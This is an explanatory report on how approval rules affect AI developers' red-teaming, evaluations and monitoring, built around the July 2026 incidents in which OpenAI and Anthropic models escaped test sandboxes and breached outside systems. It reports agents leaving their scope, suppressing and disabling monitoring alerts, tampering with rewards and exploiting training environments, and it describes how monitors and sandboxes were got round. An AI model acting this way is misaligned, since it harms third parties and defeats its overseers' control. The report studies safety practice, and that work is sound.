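# How approval requirements for internal red-teaming and safety testing affect developers' willingness to run them

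## What it means to approve a safety test

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test their own models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT, to find out whether they are dangerous. Staff try to make the models misbehave, measure what harm the models could help people do, and monitor the models' behavior during training and use. Much of this work can begin immediately, but some of it first needs permission from an executive, a lawyer, a security team or a government. An approval requirement is a rule that a test may not start, continue or restart until a named person or body, the approver, agrees.

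An approval requirement can stop a reckless test. It may also lead people to run fewer tests, or to propose only those they expect to be approved, so that dangers nobody looked for remain in the model. AI companies have published little evidence on how large this loss is or which kinds of approval keep it small. Economics offers predictions, and medicine, defence, software, environmental regulation and finance have longer records of how people behave when they need approval to look for problems.

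### Red-teaming, safety evaluations and monitoring

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking one's own system to find its failures before others do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains and tests its models in sandboxes, computer environments sealed off from the outside world, and it needs to know whether the seals hold. So, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries and contact other AI agents from which they are supposed to be cut off. (An agent is a model that acts on its own with tools, such as a web browser or a command line.)

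A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, that could cause harm. It has a set question and a rule for scoring the answer. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes one from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which a second AI model plays the user and the conversation drifts. In one example, the user asks about a romance scam a little at a time, presenting it as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless on its own. The model under test fails if it responds inappropriately at any point in the conversation.

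Monitoring is continuous or sampled review of what models do while developers train, test or use them. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI does this. Probes check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and automated investigators go through the full transcript and decide whether a person should step in. When a model in training got onto the internet in September 2026, this system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human responder started working on the alert three minutes later.

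A red-team exercise starts at a definite point, so a company can easily require approval before it begins. Monitoring runs continuously, and permission for it tends to concern who may read what.

### Why anyone has to ask

Testers often need to run a model with fewer safeguards than the public version has, because a model that refuses to answer shows little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. They often use a "helpful-only" version. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* warns that a malicious employee could use such a version for a cyberattack, and that weak security could let outsiders reach it. The model can also do damage unprompted. In July 2026, OpenAI models without guardrails broke out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared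 this to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and landing on people who were never aboard.

A second reason is that a test can produce dangerous knowledge. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), evaluators assess whether a model would give people with low or medium resources real help towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. If it would, a thorough test may well produce material that should not be left unsecured.

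Safety work can also involve private data. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a plan to log all critical development activity once AI can automate or sharply accelerate AI research, and to have AI search the logs for problems, including worrying behaviour by the company's own employees. A privacy lawyer has good reason to want a say in such monitoring.

None of this applies to the romance-scam conversation, at least if the testers run it on a model with its ordinary safeguards. An approval rule that sends both kinds of test through the same form burdens the harmless test because of the other's risks.

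### Four permissions that are easy to confuse

In safety testing, a developer's "approval" can mean a decision to run a test, restart one after a problem, release a model based on the results, or share what the testers found.

OpenAI's training guidelines, published on 29 September 2026, put a condition on one kind of test. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company advises developers to attack their own sandboxes with checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), but only "subject to a safety analysis", which somebody has to do before the attack begins.

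Some approvals are for restarting work after something has gone wrong. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, then an unreleased model, until the work met stricter security controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the pause was still in place on 18 August. When the request is to restart work rather than start it for the first time, the approver can cite the earlier accident as a reason to refuse.

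A release gate is a rule that a model may not advance or go on sale until somebody has reviewed its test results. The approver uses those results to judge the model.

Permission to share findings comes last and has its own process. In September 2026 OpenAI began letting any employee flag a case of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developers intended, for possible publication. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, with no fixed timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Where a case affects outsiders, OpenAI's security and legal duties take priority, according to Outlook India's *You Are Freed*. Earlier that year, OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki site and chose not to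 disclose it, according to Reuters findings reported in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

These permissions can have opposite effects on whether tests get run. A researcher who needs permission to run a test has to fill in a form, wait, and risk a refusal or an uncomfortable meeting before finding anything. If the test does find something, most of the benefit goes to users, the public and the company at large. If the researcher never asks, usually nobody notices, because there is no record of a test that nobody proposed. With a release gate, however, the product team cannot ship without test results, so the people most eager to ship also want the tests done.

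A gate, though, creates demand for tests that count towards release and for results that pass. Anthropic had a related problem with its testing schedule. Until October 2024, its policy called for a comprehensive assessment every three months, which Anthropic found "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing". It changed the trigger for an assessment to six months of accumulated improvements after a model's initial training, or a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines raw computing power with the efficiency of the methods used.

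The two kinds of permission can also apply to the same test. A gate may require an evaluation on a helpful-only model, while a security rule requires a signature before anyone loads that model. The approver is then under pressure from a launch date, and may approve a sensible test faster but may also approve a careless one.

### OpenAI's release gate

OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages: research, in which staff train and test it in sandboxes; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, in which customers get it. As of November 2026, OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next. During training, when the company is least sure how the model will behave, it relies on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the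 model's own alignment and on controls in the system around it. For Astra, OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation before broader internal use.

OpenAI is less definite about who signs off. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group", an internal panel of leaders from across the company, with oversight by a committee of its foundation's board. The word "may" does not require this review. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the older policy that the company committed in August 2026 to revising, sets out the roles more firmly. The advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board committee oversees the decision.

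There is a further checkpoint before training begins. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the September guidelines call for a written safety case, a structured argument that a training run is safe, and give several senior managers a veto each. The research managers in charge of the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This approval covers training, but it is likely to act as a gate that encourages testing, because a safety case needs evidence and managers whose bonus or promotion may depend on it have a reason to gather that evidence.

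The gate has stopped at least one flagship product. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Product teams that saw this happen have a strong motive to get their models tested early. Establishing whether they now test more would require counts of tests from before and after the gate was introduced. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow releases.

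### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about approving tests

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, names who must approve several kinds of decisions, but it does not name anyone who must approve a test before it runs. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models. That officer and the chief executive together approve the Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which must include its evaluation results. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve a report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create. The trust also approves the choice of outside reviewers.

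Anthropic once had something closer to that. The first version of its policy, from 2023, called for the board to approve evaluations in advance. Anthropic dropped this arrangement in October 2024, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for board approval to be practical. This is direct testimony from an AI developer that an approval rule fitted its testing badly, and it deserves some weight, but it is narrow. The rule covered the choice of evaluations, and the problem was that any list went out of date. Anthropic did not report that testers had become unwilling to test.

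The 2024 revision also set lighter requirements for safety testing than for public release. If a model needed the company's stronger safeguards, Anthropic required a pass in intensive red-teaming for general availability, but required access controls and monitoring instead for internal use and safety testing. In practice this is close to a standing authorisation, meaning permission given once for a whole class of work, because anyone with access may run tests within limits and under monitoring.

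Under Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework, when a model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold, an unidentified "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before any external deployment. For risks from automated AI research and from misaligned models, the same requirement applies to high-risk internal use. The passages on risk assessment and the section on governance mention no one whose approval a tester needs. The governance section amounts to a single paragraph about clearly allocated responsibilities and "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* fairly describes it as thin.

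Both documents concern severe risks and the decision to go ahead with a model. Rules about who may load a helpful-only version, use a large block of computing time or touch customer data could easily be in internal manuals, so the absence of such rules here doesn't show that testers at either company can do as they please. But an outsider cannot learn from these policies how hard it is to get a test started.

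### How approval rules differ

To describe a rule properly one would need to know five things about it.

Approval requirements differ partly in who has to sign. A colleague on the security team who understands the test can answer in an afternoon, while a board committee may meet only once a quarter. The number of approvers also matters. If three managers each have a veto and each independently turns down one request in ten, about 27 requests in every 100 will be rejected, compared with ten under a single manager.

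Approval requirements also differ in whether permission covers one test or many. Per-test approval lets the approver examine each test closely, but the tester has to seek permission every time. A standing authorisation only has to be obtained once, but it gives the approver less control over each test. OpenAI's continuous attacks on its own sandboxes would be hard to sustain if every attempt needed new approval.

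Timing is the third. The approver can decide beforehand, or the company can let the test go ahead and examine it later, which is after-the-fact review. Review afterwards cannot undo a leak or an intrusion, so its appeal depends on what could go wrong. (How these designs compare in practice is a matter for later evidence.)

Rules also differ in what happens when nobody answers. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if no one acknowledges a high-priority alert within the time limit, according to IT之家. That is the right default for a run that may be doing damage. But if the same default applies to requests for permission to test, a busy approver can block the work by not replying. The alternatives are to pass the request to a deputy or to treat silence as consent after a set number of days.

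The last feature, which gets the least attention, is whether skipping a test also needs a signature. If only running the test needs one, skipping it is always easier. Google DeepMind lets staff omit the main capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, but only if the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable, so someone has to sign off on the omission.

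### What to count, and what not to count as reluctance

An approval rule can affect four outcomes, which don't necessarily change together. The number of tests is the easiest to understand and also the most easily misread, because a company that automates its evaluations can run thousands more without testing for anything new.

Scope covers which models the testers examine, with which safeguards removed, for how long and with whose help. Permission requirements can narrow a test that still goes ahead. For example, Apollo Research is one of four outside organisations that OpenAI took on as embedded assessors in November 2026. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).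 OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. A tally of tests would count this assessment the same with or without the restriction.

Delay is the time between proposing a test and starting it, or between pausing a test and restarting it. It is a bigger problem in AI than in slower fields, because the developer may have moved on to another version of the model by the time permission arrives.

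Approval requirements can also affect what people write down. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The pressures inside a company are less visible. Staff who expect an approver to read their proposal may describe the test more blandly than they would to a colleague, or try something informally and keep no record, so paperwork can increase while containing less useful information.

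All four outcomes can also worsen for reasons other than reluctance. Willingness to test means how often developers start tests, and how far they pursue them, when they are able to. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its testing while it rebuilt its security. After the September escape it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The number of tests per week would fall in both periods even if every researcher was eager to continue. Shortages of staff, computing power or model access would have the same effect.

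Developers' unwillingness to run safety tests lies in the requests they could have made but didn't, which makes it hard to count. A refused request isn't a sign of unwillingness, because the tester was willing and the approver said no. Refusal rates leave out the requests that nobody made, so a low rate proves little. An approver who turns down almost nothing may be lenient, or may work with people who have learned what not to ask for.

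## Case reports from OpenAI and Anthropic after the test incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models running with reduced safeguards had reached outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and Anthropic's gained access to the systems of three organisations. Both companies stopped many of their tests and then had to decide which could restart and on what terms.

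The accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in the weeks after the incidents include dates, conditions for restarting and a few costs, which is more than AI developers usually reveal about approval for testing. But the companies were writing about themselves, under public pressure, and their subject was security, so neither set out to describe how its researchers reacted to needing approval.

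### How tests ran before July

Neither company mentions anyone having to approve individual cyber evaluations before the incidents, and at OpenAI it was easy to keep a test running once it had started. On 27 June an automated alert led OpenAI's security responders to a cyber evaluation whose agents were behaving in unintended ways. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The activity continued until it knocked out an internal service on 4 July. Security staff fixed the flaws they knew about, cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents again had internet access they were not supposed to have. OpenAI does not say who decided to restart the evaluations or whether the restart required anyone's decision.

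Requiring approval for the restart on 7 July might not have helped much, because the approver would probably have had the same incomplete information as the leaders who handled that month's outage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team inside the company had noticed agents getting onto the internet as early as late May, but those leaders did not understand what the agents had been doing.

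OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It ran them on many frontier training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. Business Today reports that when the company later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

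Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These checks missed breaches for months. The earliest incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April, and it later found another from January. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the breaches either.

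### OpenAI's pause and its restarts

By 20 July OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym, the evaluation at the centre of the incident, from running, and by 23 July it reported shutting down all work on the family of research models mainly responsible. It did not automatically clear lower-risk cyber evaluations to resume. It also paused inference (running a trained model, as opposed to training it) in its research clusters for any run of a frontier model that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. The pause probably covered many evaluations unrelated to hacking, because testing an AI agent generally means giving it tools.

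OpenAI restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and then "worked through each workload individually", according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A workload is a computing job or a set of them, such as a batch of evaluations. To resume, a workload had to meet conditions on its environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes. This was in effect per-test approval, although OpenAI does not call it that. OpenAI restricted internet access in a similar way. High-risk workloads may use at most a cached service, and other research may fetch live pages only case by case.

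On 7 August, after several days of evaluations, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI tightened security again, requiring all work involving Astra and all other cyber-related work to meet the strictest security requirements. Evaluators therefore had more tests to run and fewer places to run them. OpenAI said it would scale up testing of Astra before any release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), while its technical staff were telling the Black Hat security conference that they had slowed testing down to improve security. One of them, Michael Dalton, described the company as "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

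By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements, but OpenAI wrote that "a significant number of workloads remain paused" until staff had moved them to more secure environments. Safety and alignment work was to move first. This is a sensible way to limit the harm that a security review does to safety testing, because other research waits longer instead. It is unclear how well this worked, since OpenAI did not say how many safety workloads were queued or how long they waited. On 26 August, it described some research workloads as "slowly resuming".

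OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while staff did smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather evidence that the model would behave well. The large run could not start without test results, so the pause worked like a release gate.

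The Hugging Face incident does not explain all of this. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the incident, and describes the pause as the company's first in AI development over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports a briefing in which chief scientist Jakob Pachocki spoke of preparing for similar advances outside OpenAI. Astra's capabilities would probably have forced OpenAI to tighten its rules in August regardless of what happened in July.

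#### Who may approve a restart

OpenAI's plans for approvals were still vague at the end of August. On 26 August it promised clearer rules on how to escalate concerns, which teams must handle them, and who can halt a run or let it resume. In the technical report it listed the decisions that needed an owner, including pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, notifying outsiders and approving restoration. OpenAI did not name the owners, set a deadline for their answers or explain what happens if they don't reply.

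Earlier in 2026, OpenAI stopped internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model got around its sandbox. The company restored limited access some weeks later, after checking that new monitoring caught more of the model's past misbehaviour. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, objects that nobody outside OpenAI knows what standard the monitoring had to meet. OpenAI's framework halts development at the critical level until the company has specified safeguards "that would meet a Critical standard", which the post calls circular. The post also reports a search of the wider literature that found many thresholds for when a developer should stop but almost none for when it may resume. The main exception was a set of security levels from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

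The post raises the concern that restarts are too easy, but unpublished or unwritten criteria can also make them too hard. A researcher who doesn't know what would satisfy the approver cannot prepare a good request and may decide not to make one. OpenAI's August requirements on isolation, network access and monitoring address part of the complaint, since a team can check its own work against them, but they do not specify how much evidence of good behaviour is enough.

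### Compulsory monitoring at OpenAI

After the incident, OpenAI made monitoring a condition of testing. The requirement now applies to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. From 7 August it also covered every use of Astra with tools. By the end of October, OpenAI was monitoring all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as employees' use of its coding tool, Codex.

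OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to a page.

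Monitoring lets a test start without waiting for approval, but somebody may interrupt it. Cyber evaluations seem especially likely to be interrupted, because they ask a model to do things that would look alarming in any other setting. If false alarms stopped many good tests halfway, researchers might come to dread monitoring as much as slow approval. OpenAI's August accounts give no false-alarm rate, so it is hard to judge how often this happens.

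Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with wide variation between workloads. If that came out of a team's fixed compute budget, the team could run about a sixth less testing (100 units of compute would cover about 83 units of tests and 17 of monitoring). This would reduce the team's capacity to test even if its willingness stayed the same. Willingness might also fall if each team had to find the compute itself, but a central budget would remove that deterrent. OpenAI does not explain which arrangement it uses.

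### Anthropic's halt and its terms for outside testers

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. On 23 July Anthropic began checking its own records for similar events. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On the first day of the review, staff saw transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and the company stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified all three incidents it later reported, which came from six runs.

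Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. No approver could read a request for every run, and almost all the runs would have deserved approval. At this scale, approval can only help if it applies to something less numerous, such as test environments or outside partners. Anthropic's later rules mostly take this approach.

Anthropic's first search was quick and incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, the company found a set it had missed, which included the January incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and the company found no further cases of similar or worse severity. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, but by September it had concluded that the models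 had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly.

#### The return of cyber evaluations

Anthropic had resumed both internal and external cyber evaluations by 31 August. The internal ones had stopped only "briefly", and the external ones for at most 39 days. During the pause, the company built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests into stronger sandboxes. Higher-risk training tasks stopped for several weeks, and at the end of August some still needed a manual review or an updated classifier before they could resume.

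Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Before a run, examine the sandbox for weaknesses and then have the model try to escape from it, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
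- Confirm that each challenge has a solution, because agents faced with an impossible task tend to look for a way around it.
- State in every prompt which targets and actions are in scope.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, and end the exercise if it leaves that scope.

This resembles a standing authorisation, because a partner accepts the conditions once and can then run covered tests without asking Anthropic about each one. Customers who use models with their safeguards on do not have to follow these practices, so the practices do not apply to a test like the romance-scam conversation.

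Tests that need internet access are the exception. For these, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether it could reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its declared scope. The question is reasonable, but case-by-case decisions like this can take a long time, and Anthropic gives no deadline and does not name who decides.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, allowed internet access in an evaluation that began on 25 July so that the agents could find their own tools and work more like real attackers. Three days later, through its security monitoring, it found actions it had not authorised. It contained them within about an hour of detection, according to OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026). Of the 19 events that the institute identified, two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved another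 developer's. An offline test would have been safer, but the institute would have learned less from it about what a real attacker could do with these models.

OpenAI announced on 4 August that it would review how it handles outside tests, including how it assesses requests to enable internet access or lower safeguards. Irregular, a security company that built test environments for both developers, had already paused the evaluations involved in a separate incident with OpenAI's models. For a few weeks, then, the developer, the testing company or both could stop an outside cyber tester's work.

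The preparation that Anthropic asks for is likely to burden small testers more than large ones. Having a model attack its sandbox at length, under supervision, takes about as much work for a partner that runs ten evaluations as for one that runs ten thousand. Some may decide that a modest test is no longer worth the trouble, although Anthropic does not report whether any partner declined its terms or dropped a planned test. On the other hand, the terms also add some testing, because one of the conditions is itself a red-team exercise.

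### The April freeze on training environments

Anthropic had already tried a stricter kind of approval in spring 2026, for training rather than testing. A reinforcement learning environment combines a task for the model with a rule for scoring its work. If the rule has a loophole, the model may learn to cheat. By that spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one that its automated checks flagged.

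In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month and asked the environments' owners to spend that time testing and fixing them. It also rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass certification again before being used in another training run. During the freeze the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from exploitable scoring to broken tasks, and it reinstated them only once they were fixed.

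In this case, an approval requirement coincided with more checking. Owners had to test their environments to get them back into training, so certification gave them the same incentive to test as a release gate would. But the 10% figure does not isolate the effect of certification, because Anthropic had also given staff a month, an agreed technical specification and an instruction to look for faults. Anthropic also does not report what share of environments its checks had flagged before the freeze.

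Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false positives, which left flawed environments in training too long. It does not explain why the reviewers did this. They may have been overloaded, given how far the checks had fallen behind, and may also have been reluctant to hold up a colleague's work. The company was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

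An Anthropic experiment gives some idea of the harm that wrongly dismissing a warning could cause. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had judged exploitable. In simulated tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy an automated grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the simulated cybersecurity tests. The warnings that reviewers dismissed were therefore about a real danger, but a few missed flags in a large and mostly sound collection would presumably do much less damage, because Anthropic had gathered bad environments together on purpose.

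### Delayed tests and careless tests

One reading of these events is that security review got in the way of safety work. Both companies report delays. OpenAI had evaluations waiting for new infrastructure in late August, when it most needed to understand Astra, and Anthropic's outside partners could not run cyber tests on unreleased models for up to five and a half weeks.

On the other reading, too little scrutiny caused both the incidents and the delays that followed. If someone had made the routine check that Anthropic's test environments were offline, the company might not have had to stop its cyber evaluations in July. Anthropic lists this check, along with live monitoring and a more thorough reading of transcripts, among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. An hour's check before each evaluation would slow testing a little, but much less than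 the halt to the whole programme that skipping it helped to cause.

The second reading is more convincing for Anthropic than for OpenAI. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about, so an approver with a checklist would probably have approved the test. OpenAI lacked monitoring during the run and a quick way for the people who saw the warnings in May and June to get it stopped. Its case therefore supports the power to interrupt a test more than a requirement for approval beforehand.

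Neither reading is strong evidence about willingness. The researchers whose evaluations were waiting in August weren't allowed to run them, but as far as anyone can tell, they were still willing to. There are even signs that willingness increased. After the incidents, Anthropic added pre-release tests aimed at the behaviour it had missed, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, and OpenAI began building automated attacks on its own research environment. But both companies were under intense public scrutiny, and they may act differently in an ordinary year.

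Measuring willingness would first require counts of tests proposed, started, refused, withdrawn and postponed, with the dates of each request and decision. The counts should separate risky tests from harmless ones and cover some months before and after the rules changed. A company could recover most of this from its job schedulers and request forms.

Tests that researchers never requested are harder to find. A company could compare the tests its teams planned before the new rules with those they later asked to run, or survey researchers anonymously about which ideas they dropped and why. OpenAI moved workloads to the new environments in stages, so the pause ended weeks earlier for some teams than for others. An analyst could check whether the teams that waited longer went on to propose fewer tests, but would have to account for the order not being random, since safety work moved first.

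Neither company includes any of these figures in its published accounts of the incidents. Anthropic's 141,006 runs and 481 million transcripts are the totals covered by a search, and do not show whether testing rose or fell. OpenAI reports pausing a "significant number" of workloads but does not give the total number of workloads for comparison.

### The consequences of disclosure

A developer might also test less because it fears the consequences of finding a problem. OpenAI's experience since July gives some grounds for that fear.

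A coalition of 15 states soon called on OpenAI for transparency and accountability, contending that the company had run an experimental model without adequate safeguards or oversight (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November.

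Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its testing, misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance, which California law defines as harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Much of his evidence comes from OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that his claim that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing rests on cases OpenAI reported to his office, and notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. He also cites the company's October disclosure that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint also includes research OpenAI published a month later,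 which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its framework for reporting misalignment, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. Anthropic, which reported breaches of real systems nine days after OpenAI did, is not a named defendant. But the incidents differed in scale, and Bonta's office may have had other reasons for not naming Anthropic.

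The direct penalties look small. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, although courts can count violations in other ways. Bonta is also asking a judge to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, which could cost far more. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on any of the claims.

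In the suit, Bonta objects to OpenAI's "choice to test models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight, not to testing as such, and he wants the court to require monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A company lawyer could still draw the unhelpful lesson that a developer which looks less hard for escapes will have fewer to report. But Bonta also accuses the company of a lack of transparency, so silence would not have been a safe strategy either. OpenAI's legal troubles also began before the test results, since at least eight states were already suing it over harm that they say ChatGPT did to users.

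So far OpenAI has continued to disclose safety problems publicly. On 16 September, after the states had begun asking questions, it published a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, together with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In the week of California's suit, it announced the agreements with its four embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI's statement that these efforts also support its commitments under an accord with the White House, so they are weak evidence of what it would do without outside pressure. In early December the suit was less than three weeks old. If it makes OpenAI's researchers slower to look for problems, or more guarded in what they write down, the effect will take longer than that to appear and may never be visible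 in anything the company publishes.

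## Interviews and testimony from people who run the tests

Researchers can remember which tests they decided not to propose and why, so interviews and testimony can reveal missing tests that company records don't show. But these accounts come from people who chose to speak, often after falling out with their employer, and who usually saw only part of how managers reached a decision.

### Red-teamers in China

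For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who attack generative AI systems or work closely with those who do. The interviewees included red-teamers employed by technology companies, contractors, engineers who did the work alongside their main job, university researchers and an outside expert on a government project. The team recruited through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked the first participants to suggest others. The interviews averaged 46 minutes, excluding two early ones used to refine the questions. Two team members coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

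The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. People this junior know what they were told to do, but they probably weren't in the meetings where managers decided what to allow. Five were university researchers, who don't have a product to ship.

Ren and colleagues describe three ways in which organisations weaken red-teaming: resistance, minimal compliance (they call it "mediocracy") and inertia.

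Resistance means opposing the changes that a finding calls for. One contractor's team got an AI weather-forecasting product to produce fake disaster reports, and the leaders thought the results might make good promotional material. Then the team broke into the system behind the product and paused its weather sensors. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which lay in the system's basic design, and the leaders furiously ordered the attacks to stop. Another contractor recalled a boss hinting, on the fifth day of a test, that the testers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Both contractors worked for outside testing firms, whose managers need to keep their clients.

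Minimal compliance means looking only for the harms that a regulator is likely to punish. The outside expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, writing prompts to see whether it would repeat any of them. At a social media company, each member of a four-person team monitored a different set of keywords, and the team discussed nothing beyond those sets. An engineer at an e-commerce company said it would not be the least compliant company on AI safety, but would aim to be the second least.

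Inertia limits what testers find, because they keep searching in the ways they have learned. One university researcher said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to search for faults along the same lines. The expert on the government project recalled a manager telling the team to use its imagination and avoid attacks already described online, since the engineers would have fixed those. A team that follows this advice doesn't check whether the engineers had fixed those attacks.

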